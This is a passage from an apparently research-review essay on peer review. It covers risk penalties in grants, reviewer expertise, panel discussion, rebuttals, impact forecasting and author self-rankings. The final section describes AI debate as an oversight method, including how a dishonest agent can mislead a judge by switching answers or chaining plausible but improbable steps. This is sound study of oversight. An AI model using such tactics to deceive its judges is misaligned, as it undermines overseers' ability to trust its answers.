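A funder may reasonably avoid projects that are likely to fail, so lower renewal rates for risky work are not necessarily a mistake. To test whether the penalty was excessive, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the grants that the NIH did renew. If risky grants had to meet a higher standard, the ones that were renewed should have done better than the others. Papers from the riskier renewed grants did attract more citations in patents, but on the measure based on extreme citation counts, the result reversed after they adjusted for the earlier papers.

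Better results from risky grants are also weak evidence of bias in this test, because risky grants can do better even when they face the same bar as safe ones. Suppose safe and risky projects have the same average quality, but the quality of risky ones varies twice as much. If the NIH funds everything above that average, the risky projects it funds will exceed the average by twice as much as the safe ones. The penalty was also larger for new investigators, which is harder to justify because a funder can learn more from taking a chance on someone without a record. If there is a penalty, it is too weak to reverse the ranking of funded grants, since better-scored ones produced more top-cited papers in Li and Agha's data.

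Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found in an experiment that a proposal's risks predicted scores more strongly than its strengths did. According to their conference abstract, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, 605 experienced reviewers each read comments on two versions of an imaginary proposal and scored both, in either order. In one version, the investigator had little experience of leading research, the project lacked pilot studies, or both. The odds of a worse score were 15 times higher with the inexperienced investigator, 22 times higher without pilot studies and 36 times higher with both problems.

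These figures have very wide margins of error (the first runs from 3.4 to 66), but the direction is clear. Reviewers who were more open to new experiences were no more lenient. Risk lowered scores overall and also made them more scattered. But a missing pilot study makes failure more likely without making success more valuable, so any sensible reviewer would mark it down. The experiment therefore shows how heavily reviewers weigh signs of risk, but not whether they would reject a risky project whose potential benefits justified the risk.

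### Scores and disruption at an AI conference

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared review scores at ICLR with how far each paper later changed the direction of research. The disruption index works poorly there because the papers have few citations from one another, and most values fall near 0 or 1. Huang mainly used a newer score, the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM). A computer program takes many random walks along the citations between ICLR papers and uses them to give each paper two vectors, or lists of 100 numbers. One vector, p, represents the earlier work that the paper grew out of, and the other, f, the later work that grew out of it. The score is

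EDM = 1 − cos(f, p).

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, meaning later research continued along the earlier path, and 1 if they are at right angles.

Among the 22,302 papers with an EDM score, the correlation between that score and the average review score was −0.003. Accepted papers had an average EDM of 0.760 and rejected ones 0.762. The top tenth by EDM contained 9.5% of the accepted papers and 10.3% of the rejected ones. Prejudice against disruptive work should have made the correlation clearly negative. At face value, the result means reviewers could not recognise such work or were not looking for it. Huang leans towards the second explanation and suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference.

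A poor measure of disruption would also produce a correlation near zero. EDM identified the 2% of papers most cited by other ICLR papers (AUC 0.83), but EDM scores and citation counts come from the same citation network, so this is not an independent check. EDM also put one prize-winning and influential paper on generative models at only the 26th percentile, because the research that followed the paper stayed close to the research before it. Huang warns that the ranks of individual papers depend on details of the computation.

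Some of the mismatch between review scores and EDM varied by topic. Papers on the fashionable topics of text-to-video generation and vision transformers ranked about 25 percentile points higher on review scores than on EDM. Papers on quantum machine learning ranked 19 points lower, and those on safe reinforcement learning 9 points lower. Reviewers may share a preference for popular topics, or EDM may be lower in crowded fields, where hundreds of papers build on the same few predecessors. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

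### Whether closer expertise helps

In the medical school experiment, reviewers who worked closer to a proposal's topic gave it lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the MeSH terms of the proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers. After allowing for each reviewer's general harshness, the closest reviewer scored a proposal 0.86 points lower than the most distant one. Reviewers were assigned at random, so differences in quality between proposals cannot explain the gap.

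Self-interest probably doesn't explain why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Reviewers who wanted to hold back rivals should have been especially harsh on the closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also novel, but scores fell steadily with closeness and novelty didn't affect the trend. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. They also found that ranking the 150 proposals by the scores of their closest reviewers, instead of all their reviewers, moved each proposal by an average of 32 places. A random shuffle would move each by about 50. They take this as a sign that specialists are more discerning, but scores from fewer reviewers are also more affected by chance, and no outcomes were available to show which ranking was better.

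Harshness does no damage if it applies equally to every proposal, but it puts a proposal at a disadvantage when specialists review it and outsiders review its competitor. If two equally good proposals have reviewers at the 20th and 80th percentiles of distance from the subject, the one with the closer reviewers will score about half a point lower.

Expert reviewers were also harsher in ordinary grant review, where they could see applicants' names. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* covers 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher gave worse scores, though seniority affected this relationship.

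Danielle Li's 2017 study of NIH panels found that reviewers favoured work close to their own rather than judging it more harshly. It measured closeness by whether panel members had cited an applicant's earlier work. Applicants they had cited were more likely to win a grant, but the panels' decisions about these applicants also matched a citation-based measure of quality better. Li concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work close to their own.

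Li's result probably differs because citing an applicant is different from sharing a topic with them. A reviewer who cites an applicant has usually read the work and found it useful, and may know the person. NIH panels also discuss applications, which gives an informed supporter a chance to persuade the other reviewers. Visible names alone cannot explain the difference, because the reviewers of the 725 applications saw names too. Together, the studies suggest that specialists are hard on their own subject but kinder to colleagues whose work they already use.

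Whether specialists are harsher or more favourable reviewers does not show whether they predict impact better. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a registered trial that would test this directly. Biomedical scientists are randomly assigned a proposal that is either close to their own publications or further away, and they predict what the project will produce. Franzoni then compares their predictions with the project's actual publications, citations, media and policy mentions, clinical collaborations and inventions. The plan requires at least 490 predictions, enough to detect a difference in average error of about 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.27, so a smaller benefit from expertise could go undetected.

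The trial will also measure how much averaging reviewers' predictions helps, which depends on whether reviewers err in the same direction. Suppose a project ends up at the 60th percentile for citations. If three reviewers predict the 40th, 70th and 85th, they are wrong by 18 points on average, but their average prediction of 65 is wrong by only 5. If they predict the 75th, 80th and 85th, they are wrong by 20 points on average, and their average prediction of 80 is also wrong by 20. Franzoni planned to finish the trial by the end of February 2026. The registration, last updated in December 2025, contains no results.

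## Whether discussion and rebuttal improve the judgment

AI debate only works if its human judge reaches a better answer after hearing two sides than by reading alone. Conference organisers hope for a similar improvement when they ask reviewers to discuss a paper. According to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, the reviewers are meant to correct each other's misconceptions and agree, or else reduce their dispute to concrete arguments that a chair can settle.

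Discussion could make reviewers agree, improve the research, or help reviewers predict its impact, and it can do one without the others. For example, if reviewers who gave a paper 3, 5 and 7 all move to 5, they agree perfectly, but their average is unchanged and predicts impact no better than before. Several studies have tested whether discussion produces agreement, and a few have looked at whether criticism improves papers. There is very little evidence on whether scores predict impact better after discussion than before it.

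### Agreement within and between panels

If discussion pools what reviewers know, two panels scoring the same proposal should agree more after discussing it. Fogelholm and colleagues tested this in 2012 at the Academy of Finland by randomly assigning 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 health research proposals. Wang reports that the panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' first scores.

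Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, analysed the discussions in the recreated NIH panels. Four panels reviewed cancer research applications from a shared pool and spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the better-scored half. Discussion cut the typical gap between the highest and lowest of the three assigned reviewers' scores from 1.9 points to 0.9. Agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 to 0.55.

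Panels differed more from each other after discussion. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the difference between the highest and lowest panel average rose from 0.7 points to 1.3. One application started with averages of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 in three panels and finished with scores of 50, 26 and 21 on the NIH's scale from 10 to 90.

Triage probably explains part of this widening. Panels discussed only applications with good first scores, so the averages for these 12 all started between 2.0 and 3.3, which left little room for large gaps. Final scores were not limited this way. Alpha between panels also fell, from 0.23 to −0.05, but the 0.23 includes applications that panels never discussed. Among the discussed applications, alpha was already −0.01 before discussion. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion did not improve agreement between panels, but weak evidence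 that it made agreement worse.

One reason may be that panel members sometimes argued about what a score meant rather than about the science, as recordings of the meetings show. In one case, three reviewers had each announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to a 5. Pier and colleagues counted 15 challenges of this kind. Panels with more of these challenges changed their scores more often, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern. NIH percentiles largely correct for one panel scoring more harshly than another, but they cannot correct a shift that affects only one application.

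Panels can also disagree more after discussion because one of them has learned something. Suppose two panels would both give a proposal a 3, but a hidden flaw means it deserves a worse score of 5. If only one panel finds the flaw and changes its score to 5, the panels disagree by two points, but their average error has fallen from two points to one. Agreement alone cannot show whether a panel has found a real flaw or talked itself into a mistake.

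### How far discussion moves scores

Most discussions change scores only a little. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, examined 1,395 R01 applications that 61 NIH panels had discussed. The average of the assigned reviewers' first scores correlated with the panel's final score at 0.78. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 applications for European Union fellowships and training grants. Three reviewers scored each application separately, then met to agree on a joint score, and the separate and joint scores correlated at 0.96. The NIH figure is lower partly because its panels discussed only the better half of their applications. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.78 in the better half corresponds to about 0.90 for all applications.

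Even a small change in score can decide whether an application near the funding line is funded. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) compared scores before and after discussion for 260 applications in face-to-face panels and 212 in teleconferences. Each panel had seven to twelve experts, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review. At least 10% of applications crossed a potential funding line in either direction. Longer discussions had little more effect than short ones.

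Martin and colleagues reached a similar estimate. For about 13% of the NIH applications, the score moved by at least 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and ended at 1.75 or better, which was good enough for possible funding. Some of this movement may reflect the extra voters rather than changed minds, because the first average covered three people and the final one covered the whole panel.

Scores worsened more often than they improved in both studies. At the NIH, 51% got worse and 45% got better. The final score was worse than all of the reviewers' first scores in 12.5% of applications and better than all of them in 7.3%. Triage could produce this pattern even if panels gave praise and criticism equal weight. The applications that reach discussion have good first scores, some of them through luck, and rescoring will tend to worsen those.

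*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with an experiment in which 369 reviewers from seven universities evaluated 97 projects in two real funding competitions. After scoring a project, reviewers saw scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. The researchers controlled whether the scores shown were higher or lower than the reviewer's. Reviewers lowered their scores by more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

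This reaction may be rational, because a low score may reflect a serious flaw that the reviewer missed. But if everyone on a panel reacts this way, the panel will tend to favour projects without obvious weaknesses over those with unusual strengths. The programme directors at ARPA-E, by contrast, gave more weight to the most favourable review.

Some reviewers may also change a score without changing their view of the work. *NIH peer review*, a study of racial disparities in scores, found that only 43% of assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores for individual criteria, such as significance and approach. The others may have deferred to their colleagues or just not updated the form.

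### Demanding reviews and later citations

Authors can respond to criticism by changing the paper as well as by arguing. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the published correspondence between reviewers and authors for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*, a random 1,000 from each year between 2017 and 2024. A language model split the correspondence into separate criticisms and matched each one with the authors' reply. It then rated each exchange from 1 to 10 on how serious the alleged problem was, how useful the advice was for fixing it, how insightful the comment was, and how much work the authors did in response.

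Papers that faced more demanding reviews received more citations in their first three years. One extra point on the average rating for revision work was associated with about 10% more citations, compared with 5% for insight and 4% for severity. Practical advice had no clear association with citations. These estimates adjust for publication year, the size and experience of the team, and the number of reviewers and rounds.

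The subject of the criticism mattered too.

| Subject of the criticism | Difference in citations per extra point of severity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or contribution | +4.5% | Yes |
| Analysis or interpretation | +4.1% | Yes |
| Central concepts | +3.2% | Yes |
| Presentation | +2.1% | No |
| Scope | +2.0% | No |
| Logic | +1.2% | No |
| Methods | −0.4% | No |

Overall, citations were not clearly related to how often authors disputed reviewers' criticisms. But when the criticism concerned novelty, concepts, logic or scope, papers whose authors disputed it had more citations than papers whose authors responded in other ways. There was no such advantage when authors disputed criticisms about presentation or missing references.

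None of this shows that criticism made the papers more influential. All 8,000 papers had been accepted, and acceptance can create a link between criticism and impact where none existed. Suppose that important and unimportant papers are equally common, and that reviewers harshly criticize a random half of each group. An editor accepts every important paper but accepts unimportant ones only when the reviews are mild. All the harshly reviewed papers in the journal will then be important, compared with half of the mildly reviewed ones, even if the criticism didn't improve any of them.

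Ambitious claims may also attract more objections and more citations. Field of research is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues found heavier revisions in medicine and engineering than in sociology or geology, but they did not adjust their estimates for field, which also affects citations. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether stricter review causes higher impact.

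An earlier study of a physics journal, *Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (2017), points the other way. Accepted papers whose first reviews were positive in tone averaged 25 citations, compared with 14 for those with negative reviews. Both results can be right, since a reviewer may praise a paper and still ask for months of new experiments.

Comparing versions of a paper from before and after review is a better way to find out whether review improves it. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) did this for reports of medical trials. Most of the changes that reviewers requested improved the reports, but reviewers asked for few changes and missed important gaps. This is direct evidence that criticism can improve how researchers report their work, but it does not show whether the improved papers had more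 influence.

### Scores before and after authors reply

Most conference reviewers keep their scores after reading the authors' reply. In the reviews covered by *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), 29.7% of overall scores changed, mostly by half a point. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10%. Replies that offered evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague or generic ones.

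Reviewers also respond to one another. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) covers more than 4,000 reviews and 1,200 author replies from a 2018 language-processing conference. The best predictor of whether a reviewer would change a score was how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. Moving towards the others is often sensible, because an outlying score probably contains more error than most. But averaging the panel's scores already offsets much of that error, so these changes add little information about the paper.

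*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study that compares both first and revised review scores with later citations. It covers papers submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) by authors with more than one submission. The researchers compared each author's best-scored and worst-scored papers, separately for accepted and rejected papers. The table shows average citations over the 16 months from July 2023.

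| Papers and scores used | Best-scored paper | Worst-scored paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, first scores | 23.6 | 18.2 | 5.4 |
| Accepted, revised scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Rejected, first scores | 10.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Rejected, revised scores | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

Revised scores separated the accepted papers slightly better and the rejected ones slightly worse, but none of the four gaps was statistically significant. The gap for accepted papers grew by only 2.5 citations, less than the effect a single paper can have. The most cited paper had 979 citations, which adds at least 3.5 to its group's average when 280 authors are compared. Splitting the papers by the final decision also puts revised scores at a disadvantage, because the conference used them to make that decision, which narrowed their range more than that of the first scores.

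The NIH could run a stronger test by using records it already keeps to check whether final panel scores predict citations better than the assigned reviewers' first scores. If first scores correlated with citations at 0.07 and final scores at 0.09, and the two scores correlated with each other at 0.78, reliably detecting the difference would require roughly 8,600 funded grants, or about two years of R01 awards at the rate in Li and Agha's data.

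The ICML authors had also ranked their own submissions before seeing the reviews, and those rankings predicted citations much better than either set of scores. Accepted papers that their authors ranked first averaged 27 citations, compared with 14 for those ranked last. The gap was proportionally just as large among rejected papers. Authors may have promoted their favourites more, but Su and colleagues found a similar gap in the first two months, before conference publicity could have led to many new papers citing them. The authors apparently knew something about their papers that the reviewers did not learn from the rebuttals. Authors have little reason to reveal it in a rebuttal, since they gain nothing by admitting that another of their submissions is better than the one they are defending.

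## How much of research impact anyone can foresee

Reviewers' scores often correlate with later citations at only about 0.1 or 0.2. How poor that is depends on how well the best possible forecast would have done. If nobody could have exceeded 0.25, because the rest depended on experiments not yet run and on who happened to read the paper, then reviewers foresee most of the impact that could be foreseen, but they miss most of it if a well-informed reader could have reached 0.7.

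Researchers can't observe the best possible forecast, but they can look for someone who predicts impact better than reviewers do. Finding such a person shows that reviewers missed something, but failing to find one doesn't show that reviewers predict as well as anyone could. Researchers can measure the role of chance more directly by releasing the same work to several audiences and seeing how much its success varies.

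### Ideas scored before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team. Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had written some, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models and was meant to be feasible within three months.

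Si and colleagues let each recruit name preferred topics, then randomly assigned them an idea from those topics. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote four-page papers on their projects. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

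This is a small version of the test Lindner and Nakamura wanted for the NIH. The projects went ahead regardless of their first scores, so restriction of range cannot explain a weak correlation. The recruits also had to keep the proposed method. They could change only details such as the dataset, and they made about three such changes per project.

The table gives average scores from 1 to 10, and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after the work.

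| | Human ideas, before | After | Correlation | AI ideas, before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ones on every measure before the projects were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards, though none of the final differences was statistically significant when each project counted once. The size of the fall is better evidence, because it compares each idea with itself. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones, a statistically significant difference. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter because they had a finished paper to judge, but that would have lowered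 both sets of scores. Poorer execution probably doesn't explain the difference either. People with AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equal in code quality and faithfulness to the original plans.

The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and scored it accordingly. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The second group could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that would not generalise. A careful reader might have spotted some of these weaknesses in advance. One AI idea, for example, relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for human evaluators. The recruits used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, but excluding those six ideas did not change the result. The first reviewers therefore shared a partly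 avoidable error in favour of AI-written ideas.

The correlations show no sign that reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones within a group. For human ideas, reviewers predicted an average effectiveness of 4.83, very close to the eventual 4.78, but their scores for individual ideas had no relation to how those ideas turned out.

The samples are too small to conclude that the true correlations are zero. For overall scores, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas and from −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of 0.02, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.33, which includes the modest correlations found for grants and papers. The ideas were also similar in type and size, so reviewers had fewer differences to judge.

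The outcome was itself a review score from four or five reviewers per project, so even a perfect forecast might correlate with it at only about 0.8. A review score is also not the same as impact, since a project that five reviewers like may still go unread.

Outside an experiment, researchers can change the method when results disappoint them. Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. In one project they trace, a team wanted a program that could describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. The program easily learned to copy words from the table but not to write fluently, so the team kept the copying half of the design and replaced the other half with an existing language model. A reviewer forecasting that project from its first plan would have had to predict both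 the result and the team's response to it.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Predicting which of two methods will work better is a narrower task than predicting impact, and it has a definite answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods that a single paper had compared and removed the results from their descriptions. They counted a method as better if it had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. They asked 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to predict the winners of 45 pairs. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

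The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also estimated a ceiling for human performance by picking out the most accurate person on each topic, and together these five were right 60.0% of the time. That score is not a sign of skill, because if five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

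The experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide the majority. The experts therefore agreed slightly more often than chance, but the preferences they shared did not lead them to the right answer. One such preference may have been for mathematical complexity, since they often chose the more mathematical method in a set of pairs where it had lost.

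An AI system that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% on a similar task with a small model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. The first system's lead over the experts on the 45 pairs could be luck, but its result on the larger set could not. It is also unlikely to have remembered the answers, because each pair in the larger set included an idea published after the underlying model's training data ended. The written descriptions must therefore contain clues to which method will win, even if experts given nine minutes do not find them.

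*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sign for citations. It trained a language model to give papers scores that matched their later citations. Among 1,000 highly cited papers that conferences had accepted, reviewers' scores correlated with citations at 0.18 and the model's at 0.43. Both figures are hard to apply to ordinary submissions because the papers were chosen by their citations. The model may also have learned which topics attract citations, which reviewers may already know and rightly ignore.

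In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts correctly predicted only about 20% of outcomes. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. If every outcome fell into one of these two groups, an overall accuracy of 20% would mean that about a fifth were foreseeable. The experts also knew which outcomes these were. A single score for a proposal does not show whether the reviewer is making a confident forecast or guessing.

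Progress across a whole field may be easier to foresee than the fate of one project. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test in which people read background evidence and then answered questions about advances in AI research. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The advances had often already happened, and although participants were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the answer. Still, the difference from the chance-level result for pairs of methods makes sense. If twenty teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, but a forecaster would struggle to say which.

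### What authors know about their own papers

In a survey, ICML authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than the review scores did, perhaps because authors have seen more of their work than any reviewer has. According to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the organisers asked authors with several papers to rank them by quality just after the submission deadline in January 2023, and told them that the answers would not affect any decision. They received rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers.

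Su and colleagues later found citation counts for 1,527 of those papers. Papers their authors ranked first averaged twice as many citations as those they ranked last, but the medians were much closer. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last, and among rejected papers it was 3 and 2. The difference in averages therefore came mostly from a minority of highly cited papers.

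Among accepted papers, the authors' lead over the reviewers depends on one paper, which has 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but its revised review score was lower than those of their other submissions. With that paper included, the average gap between the papers ranked best and worst is 13.5 citations by the authors' rankings and 7.9 by revised review scores. Without it, the gaps would be about 10 and 11. Ranking that paper first was a success, but one success is weak evidence that authors are generally better than reviewers at finding the best accepted work.

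The evidence that authors predicted citations better than reviewers is stronger among rejected papers, where the gap was 6.1 citations by authors' rankings and 0.8 by revised review scores, and no single paper accounts for the difference. Splitting the papers by final decision puts reviewers at a disadvantage here too, but when Su and colleagues compared papers with similar review scores, the ones that authors preferred still had more citations.

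Su and colleagues suggest that authors understand the conceptual depth and limitations of their work better than reviewers do. Authors also know how many attempts failed before one succeeded, and whether the result still holds after small changes to the set-up. They know whether an earlier conference rejected the paper, and the papers they ranked last were more likely to have been rejected in this way. More than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline, so some authors may have known how other researchers were responding to their work.

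Authors can also influence the outcome by choosing which paper to present most often, whose code to maintain and which line of work to continue. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding authors' citations of their own work, but this does not remove the effect of publicity or well-kept code. Accepted papers ranked first averaged 755 "stars" (a form of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 347 for those ranked last. The difference could reflect better ideas, better software or both.

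A ranking also compares only papers by the same author. It cannot show whether one person's best paper is better than another person's worst, which is the kind of comparison a conference or funder usually has to make. Authors are poor judges of this, and earlier surveys have found that they overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance.

The rankings might be less honest if decisions depended on them. In the 2023 survey, only 59.4% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking in that case. The method that the organisers tested for using the rankings, called the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the review scores as little as possible until their order matches the author's. In symbols, it takes the average review scores y and finds the adjusted scores r that

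minimise Σ(yᵢ − rᵢ)², with r in the order the author gave.

If four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and their author says the third is better than the second, those two scores become 5.5 and the others stay the same. Under certain assumptions about what authors want, they do best by ranking their papers honestly.

Those assumptions can fail. Suppose a conference accepts every paper with an adjusted score of at least 6, and an author has a strong paper with a score of 8 and a weak one with a score of 5. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores don't change and only the strong paper is accepted. If the author ranks the weak paper higher, both scores become 6.5 and both papers are accepted. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of manipulation and others, such as favouring papers that list the author first or that a graduating student needs. Authors could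 also learn over several years how the system responds.

ICML 2026 therefore gave the rankings a smaller role, as Su and Su describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. The conference compares each paper's adjusted and original scores and tells the chair responsible for the paper how far apart they are, but not which is higher. The chair can then look at the reviews again or recruit another reviewer. An author who lies gains only a second look, which could help or hurt the paper. The organisers are also running an experiment that should give the first evidence of how authors rank their papers when the rankings have consequences.

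### Success that depends on who chooses first

Some of what determines a paper's citations happens after publication, so even a well-informed reader cannot find it in the paper. The clearest demonstration of this kind of chance comes from pop music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing others' choices, while others could see what earlier visitors to their version of the site had downloaded. Every version had the same songs, so large differences in a song's success between versions had to come from who chose first and who followed them.

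The more strongly earlier choices influenced visitors, the bigger and less predictable the hits became. The best songs still rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking that visitors saw. Most songs that falsely appeared popular later became popular.

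A simple model shows how strong this effect could be for citations. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run, every split of the citations between the two is equally likely. Half the time, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, and a reviewer who read both could not have predicted which.

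Citations are probably less arbitrary than downloads in the music experiment. Downloading a song takes a moment, but a scientist who builds on a faulty method may lose months, and so has good reason to check it first. Nobody has released the same set of papers into several separate scientific communities, so the size of the effect in science is unknown. The music experiment does show that hits can be unpredictable even when quality affects success, and that it can be easier to predict that a weak song will fail than to predict which good songs will become hits.

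This kind of luck limits how well anyone can predict citations, but not how well they can judge research. A panel can choose the better of two papers, and the other may still become famous because an influential group read it first.

Chance also affects when a scientist produces their best-known work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, analysed the publications of 2,887 physicists and data on scientists in other fields. Scientists usually publish most early in their careers, which gives them more chances of a highly cited paper then. After allowing for this, Sinatra and colleagues found that the most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in a scientist's sequence of publications. For someone with 50 papers, the 3rd is as likely to be the most cited as the 47th.

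In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the data, a paper's impact depends partly on luck, which varies from paper to paper, but also on a factor called Q, which differs between scientists and stays the same throughout a career. Reviewers can estimate Q from an applicant's earlier work, so a track record helps predict how well cited their papers will be on average, but not which paper will be cited most. If differences in Q accounted for a fifth of the variation in impact, a reviewer who knew every applicant's Q exactly could predict impact with a correlation of 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), and would have to judge the ideas to do any better.

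In the model, luck includes everything about a paper that Q leaves out, and a reader may be able to see some of it. If a physicist has good and bad ideas in random order, their best paper will fall at a random point in their sequence of papers, even if any competent colleague could recognise it on sight. The random timing therefore rules out forecasts based on career stage, but not on the work itself. The ICML authors could partly tell which of their own papers would do well, although they had written all of them at about the same point in their careers.

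## What happens when people judge debates between AI systems

Authors have little reason to tell reviewers about the weaknesses of their own papers, but in AI debate a second system is rewarded for showing the judge the weaknesses in the first system's argument. Researchers have tested whether this helps judges reach better answers, mostly on questions of fact.

### Why a lie may be easier to attack than to defend

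Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They may be right, because a false answer usually implies other false statements. The liar has to defend all of them, while the opponent only needs to find one that the judge can see is wrong.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an agent says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It then has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true figures are 15 and 10, so if the agent's figures add up to 26, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the agent has to split that half in turn. After about seven splits, the dispute is about a single number. The agent might end up claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 times 13. An agent that answered 25 could give true figures at every step, leaving its opponent no false figure to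 point to.

Thirty splits would be enough for a billion numbers. Irving and colleagues generalise the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If H is a judge who can check short arguments, a two-step debate on a question q tests whether

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true,

where x is one agent's argument and y is the other's reply. With more steps, the same judge can settle harder questions. If the debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one agent's answers can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

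In the first experiment, two AI agents debated which digit an image showed, without using language. They revealed six of the image's pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that could not see the rest. The judge correctly identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. Its accuracy in debates fell to 74.4% when the dishonest agent did not have to name its digit in advance, because that agent could then switch digits during the debate.

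The proof assumes the judge never errs on the last step, but people may reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they already believe. The judge must also let one refuted point decide the debate, even if the loser's other points sounded convincing. This rule works badly when a conclusion depends on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence, but they accept that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

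Debates about random processes can also mislead judges, because an agent can describe a sequence of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. Ten independent events that each have an even chance will all happen only about once in a thousand times, though none of them looks suspicious alone. Irving and colleagues left open how a debate should handle this.

### Early tests with a hidden text

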